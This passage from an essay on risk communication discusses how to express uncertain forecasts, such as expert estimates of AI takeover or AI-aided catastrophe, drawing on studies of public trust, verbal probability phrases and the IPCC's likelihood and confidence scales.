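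Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the method, agrees that belief and plausibility are a "rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

For the public, it is probably better to answer those two questions in words. Lohn expects ignorance about AI to produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers", and a headline about a "99.7% plausible" catastrophe would mislead almost all readers.

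### Do ranges damage trust?

Officials and scientists often fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read a short text on unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. A second group also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

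The table combines the results of the first four experiments. It gives the change in trust, in standard deviations, compared with people who read nothing about uncertainty.

| Format | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Statement in words that the figure is uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range slightly reduced readers' trust in the number and barely affected their trust in its source. The vague statement reduced trust more. The word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it also did not make readers see the number as more uncertain. In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, some readers of a real article saw an unemployment rate of "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They noticed the uncertainty and trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

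These were facts about the past and present, whereas the chance of an AI catastrophe is a forecast. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) first repeated the test with current COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people in 12 countries, then compared current with projected deaths in a UK sample of 2,309. Ranges had little effect on trust, whether the figures were current or projected.

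One reason it is risky to apply these results to AI is that the range of estimates is so wide. Van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling the width of a range hardly changed how uncertain the number seemed, so readers may not notice how wide a range from 0.1% to 20% is. It would help to add that the highest estimate is 200 times the lowest.

Second, the unemployment range reflects the limits of a survey, while the range for AI reflects disagreement among experts. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), a review by two Canadian government researchers, concludes that people often react badly to disagreement among experts but mostly neutrally or well to numerical ranges. Being honest about the disagreement over AI takeover may therefore reduce trust somewhat, but hiding it could reduce trust more later. In one study the review describes,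 a government representative lost less trust over disappointing news about a vaccine if the first announcement had admitted uncertainty. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on how people respond to hearing uncertain messages repeatedly, as they do about AI.

### "Unlikely" or "a small chance"

Words for probability also suggest what to expect. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared negative phrases such as "unlikely" with positive ones such as "a small probability" in eight experiments with 4,150 people (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*).

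In the first experiment, people thought all the phrases meant a chance of roughly 15% to 19%. But when they completed a sentence about a possible flood, 91% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why it would not happen, compared with 43% for "a small probability" and 21% for "a small possibility".

In another experiment, 802 people read a forecast about global warming reaching 3 °C and estimated how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with it.

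| Wording | Scientists who would agree (average guess) |
|---|---|
| "Unlikely" to reach 3 °C | 42 |
| "A small probability" of reaching 3 °C | 59 |
| "A 10–33% probability" of reaching 3 °C | 62 |
| "Likely" not to reach 3 °C | 40 |

The negative wording made the science look more disputed, but concern about the warming was about the same in all four groups. In a later experiment, "a small probability" did cause more concern than "unlikely". The wording also had less effect on how disputed the science looked when a forecast exceeded what people already expected.

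Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases, such as "there is a small chance," for low-probability outcomes that have scientific support. The choice is harder for AI takeover, because "takeover is unlikely" prompts readers to think of reasons it won't happen, while "there is a small chance of takeover" prompts them to think of reasons it will. A writer who wants to favor neither side should give the number. A phrase that makes experts appear to agree when they don't would also be misleading.

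The choice between a percentage and a frequency can also matter. In an experiment that Paul Slovic and colleagues published in 2000, clinicians decided whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. About twice as many refused when they read how many out of 100 similar patients would become violent as when they read the equivalent percentage, probably because frequencies make it easier to picture the people. Frequencies suit risks that recur, such as fraud or faulty references, but "10 out of 100" is an odd way to describe the chance of an AI takeover, because there are no 100 similar worlds to count.

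### Separate words for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, uses one set of terms for how probable an outcome is and another for how good the evidence is. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Its confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality and amount of the evidence and on how far the evidence and the experts agree.

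We can be highly confident that an outcome is unlikely, as with rolling a double six with fair dice, or have little confidence that it is, as with most estimates of AI takeover. The British risk register makes a similar distinction. But the likelihood terms are too broad for AI. The concerned camp's final estimate of 20% and the skeptics' 0.12% both count as "unlikely", although they differ by a factor of more than 150.

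The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the nearest thing to an IPCC report for AI, conveys uncertainty mostly in words rather than numbers. It describes the evidence for each risk, the gaps in that evidence and the points on which experts disagree. This avoids false precision where nobody has a sound number. But "experts disagree" could mean estimates of 1% and 3% or of 0.1% and 50%, which call for very different responses.

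### A forecast, rewritten

The opening sentence of the Axios article is worth rewriting because the study contained most of the missing information. The sentence merges two risks, and the version below covers only the risk from weapons and cyberattacks.

| Part | Axios' opening sentence | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI gains dangerous capabilities or causes mass harm | People use AI for weapons or cyberattacks |
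| Threshold | "could kill millions" | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society |
| Period | Next five years | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
| Conditions | None | With and without new safeguards |
| Range | None | 15% to 28% for the average |
| Source | Experts in an MIT study | 84 specialists in this risk |
| Strength of evidence | Not mentioned | Opinion that nobody can yet check |

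In full, the statement could read:

In late 2025, 84 specialists estimated the chance that people using AI for weapons or cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. A catastrophe meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. The average estimate was 21% if governments and companies add no new safeguards, and 12% if they take affordable precautions. A different group of similar experts would probably have averaged between 15% and 28% for the first case. These figures are opinions, not measured rates, and the study does not separate the risk of deaths from the risk of financial losses.

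Someone who calls the 15% to 28% "the experts' range" would make them seem to agree more than they do.

A headline can't include all this, but it can still be accurate, as in "Experts see one-in-five chance of AI-aided attacks costing a million lives or $100 billion by 2030". The first paragraph should then state the conditions and the weakness of the evidence.

### A research error, rewritten

The study of language models as labelers by Baumann and colleagues invites a similar mistake. A loose summary of its main result would be "AI gets a third of research findings wrong". A better version is:

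When GPT-4o labeled texts for social science research, its labels led to a wrong conclusion in about 31 of 100 tests, counting tests with and without a real effect equally. A conclusion counted as wrong if labels made by people led to a different one. With other models and tasks, the rate ranged from 5% to more than 65%. The figure comes from a 2025 study of 2,361 automatically generated hypotheses, so it doesn't measure the share of published papers that are wrong. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

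This statement needs no time period because the risk arises each time a researcher uses the labels. It can use a frequency because the researchers counted the errors. It is also much easier to check than a forecast of catastrophe, because anyone who doubts the figure of 31 can run the same hypotheses through a current model and compare the labels again.
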